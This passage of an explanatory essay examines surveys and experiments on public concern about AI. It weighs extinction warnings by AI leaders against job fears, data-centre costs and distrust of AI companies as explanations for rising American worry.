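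People in other countries heard about the warnings too. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew survey that used the same question in 25 countries. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. About half of adults were more concerned than excited in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. Brookings, a Washington think tank, cites a similar finding from Stanford University's AI Index, that negative sentiment is far stronger in the United States than elsewhere.

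The 16% figure is too low to call the rest of the world enthusiastic. But if the warnings turned people against AI wherever they heard them, the differences between countries should be smaller, or should depend on how much people hear about extinction. Existential risks get a slightly smaller share of the coverage of AI's harms in North America than worldwide, yet Americans are among the most worried people in the survey.

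Countries differ in many other ways, including how fast their economies are growing and how much people trust their governments. Warnings by American executives may also get less attention in countries where people rarely read American news. The comparison therefore weakens the claim that extinction warnings explain most of the distrust, but it does not show how much they contributed in the United States.

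### What a written warning does to its readers

A single frightening sentence had little effect on support for AI in a 2020 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues. Whole articles had much larger effects in a May 2024 experiment. About 3,000 Americans read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group read nothing more, another read a mock news article of just over 400 words about AI's benefits, and a third read one of about the same length about its risks. Both articles covered health care, jobs, public safety and education. Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

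| What participants rated (1–7) | Change after the hopeful article | Change after the frightening article |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on jobs, health care and other parts of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |

The frightening article had two to three times the effect of the hopeful one. It also slightly reduced people's trust that science solves problems, while the hopeful article did not increase it. Following each warning with an equally long article about cures may therefore not balance its effect.

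The control group had 1,330 members, while the two reading groups had 829 and 877. The researchers had removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on their article, but the control group had no article to read. If the groups started at the same size, this removed more than a third of each reading group. Those who remained may have been unusually patient or interested, so comparisons with the control group are a little doubtful. The two reading groups shrank by similar amounts, so the 0.91-point gap between them in support for AI is more reliable.

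A bigger problem for Baker's claim is that the frightening article warned of much smaller dangers than extinction, such as students no longer learning to write and spending more time with mobile devices than with teachers. The best evidence on the effect of extinction warnings is still the study by Hoes and Gilardi, whose headlines raised people's ratings of the danger only slightly.

Hopeful messages can also change opinion when they are about something specific. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative information about AI's effects on the environment. Those who got the positive version became more optimistic about these effects, less supportive of regulation, and more supportive of government subsidies for AI-enabled technology.

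The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises campaigners on language, has tested how to make people worry about bias instead of robot takeovers. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, then adding that it is not aware or conscious. In focus groups and interviews, some people had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. Hearing that AI is not conscious seemed to reassure them.

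The evidence for this calming effect is thin. The focus groups had 36 members and no comparison group of similar people who heard a different message. The FrameWorks Institute also ran three online experiments with 7,867 people, but those tested messages about bias and human involvement. For instance, reading about the people who build and run AI reduced agreement with the idea that AI doesn't need humans by about 4–6%. The results came out in 2026, but the institute says the experiments ran from July 2022 to March 2023, largely before the public argument about extinction. All the participants had signed up to take surveys for rewards.

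### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. He then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who put counterarguments to him, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the views of 89 audience members before and after the event.

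Kestin and Soares adapted AI Impacts' question about the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, and told people to assume that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. Using the midpoint of each range, the average answer rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change in the median looks larger, from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, because the median person crossed from one range into the next. Most people (61%) did not change their answer.

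The effect depended on how much people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate, nobody lowered it, and the average estimate rose by 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, nobody raised it and two lowered it.

This is the only one of these studies in which people heard the full argument that AI threatens extinction, including objections, from someone who believes it. But people who would attend an event for a book with that title weren't typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters who agreed with the same statement in a national poll in July 2023. They may have been unusually easy to persuade, or already so convinced that their views could shift only a little.

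The study had no comparison group that heard a different speaker, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the one they had just heard, even in an anonymous survey. Soares also helped write the study of his own talk. The results make it plausible that an hour of argument can frighten a newcomer, but most Americans have heard far less than an hour of it.

### Jobs, electricity bills and distrust

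Fear for jobs is probably the strongest rival explanation. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Overall concern about AI barely changed in those two years, but it changed a lot within age groups.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 to 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% to 73% (+12) | 39% to 55% (+16) |
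| 30–49 | 66% to 74% (+8) | 47% to 51% (+4) |
| 50–64 | 69% to 72% (+3) | 56% to 47% (−9) |
| 65 and over | 58% to 63% (+5) | 59% to 59% (0) |

The more an age group's pessimism about jobs grew, the more its general concern grew. Young adults, many of whom are looking for their first proper job, changed most on both questions. Warnings of extinction don't easily explain this pattern, because they would have had to frighten people under 30 and calm people of 55, although the young do have more years to lose. With only four groups, the pattern could be a coincidence. People who come to dislike AI for other reasons may also then expect it to destroy jobs.

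Amodei still bears some responsibility, because he has warned about job losses as well as extinction. But young people could see the threat to jobs without his warnings. Meta and Microsoft cut a combined 23,000 jobs on a single day in April 2026, and both cited their investment in AI, according to The Next Web (2026). It also reports that 23% of the public expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 73% of AI experts.

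Data centres are a newer grievance. In the October poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new ones in the country. Much of the opposition seems to be about money. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% would support a data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. People can object to higher bills without having heard of superintelligence. But anger about data centres can't explain the jump in 2023, which came before most of these disputes.

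Polls give good support to Amodei's own explanation, distrust. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. In a May survey of 2,064 adults, large majorities told CBS News that AI companies encourage AI use in order to gain power and replace workers, and two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use. In Chapman University's 2026 survey of American fears, corrupt government officials ranked first, as they do every year, AI harming politics ranked third, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh (Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*).

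Warnings can also add to distrust that already exists. In Politico's September poll, only 26% thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. Many Americans apparently distrust these executives in general but believe them when they say their product is dangerous. If so, Amodei could be right about the origin of the distrust, and Baker could still be right that the warnings made it worse.

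It is unclear whether using AI makes people less worried about it. People who use AI a lot worry about it less, according to the Chapman survey, and *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) also found that concern was linked to whether people had used a chatbot. But the share of adults who have used a chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, as Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports, and overall concern stayed the same. Perhaps enthusiasts use chatbots more, and using one does little to make a worried person less worried.

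### What people understand of the risk

Someone can be very afraid of AI and have only a vague idea of what might go wrong. In October 2025, Yahoo and YouGov surveyed 1,770 Americans. According to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. These figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have called both outcomes likely.

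That suggests many people haven't settled on a single view of what AI will become, though it isn't strictly a contradiction. Someone who is unsure may call two rival outcomes "somewhat likely", and a machine might escape control without being cleverer than everyone.

In the same poll, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 60% thought it likely that AI would help solve problems such as curing cancer. At least 13% must therefore have thought both likely. This overlap is more encouraging because it shows that some people can have both great hope and great fear about AI, like Nadia, the invented researcher whose reader took her for a pessimist.

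People's fears often don't match the ones that researchers describe. The FrameWorks participants calmed down when they learned that AI isn't conscious, so they had probably been afraid of something like Skynet becoming conscious. But loss of control doesn't require consciousness. An opponent of the warnings could fairly say that a misunderstanding had frightened these people, though a supporter could reply that their relief was also mistaken.

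Polls mostly measure worry, and people with different beliefs can give the same answer. Eight in ten Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, but some may be thinking of a system that resists its makers, and others of a company that lets software decide who gets a loan. The CBS News poll is useful because it asked separately about models acting on their own and about people misusing them, and more people worried about misuse.

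Confidence is also a poor guide to understanding. At the Harvard event, people who had known little about the arguments gained the most confidence in their estimates, about 0.8 points on a five-point scale. They may have learned a lot in an hour, but nobody checked whether they could explain the argument or the objections to it.

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his greatest concern was losing work to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said people relate to that. He didn't know where AI would end up and thought he could do nothing to control it. A pollster would count him as worried about AI, but he has taken a film plot and a sense of helplessness from the public debate. The people who signed the warnings wanted to persuade people like him that something could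 still be done.
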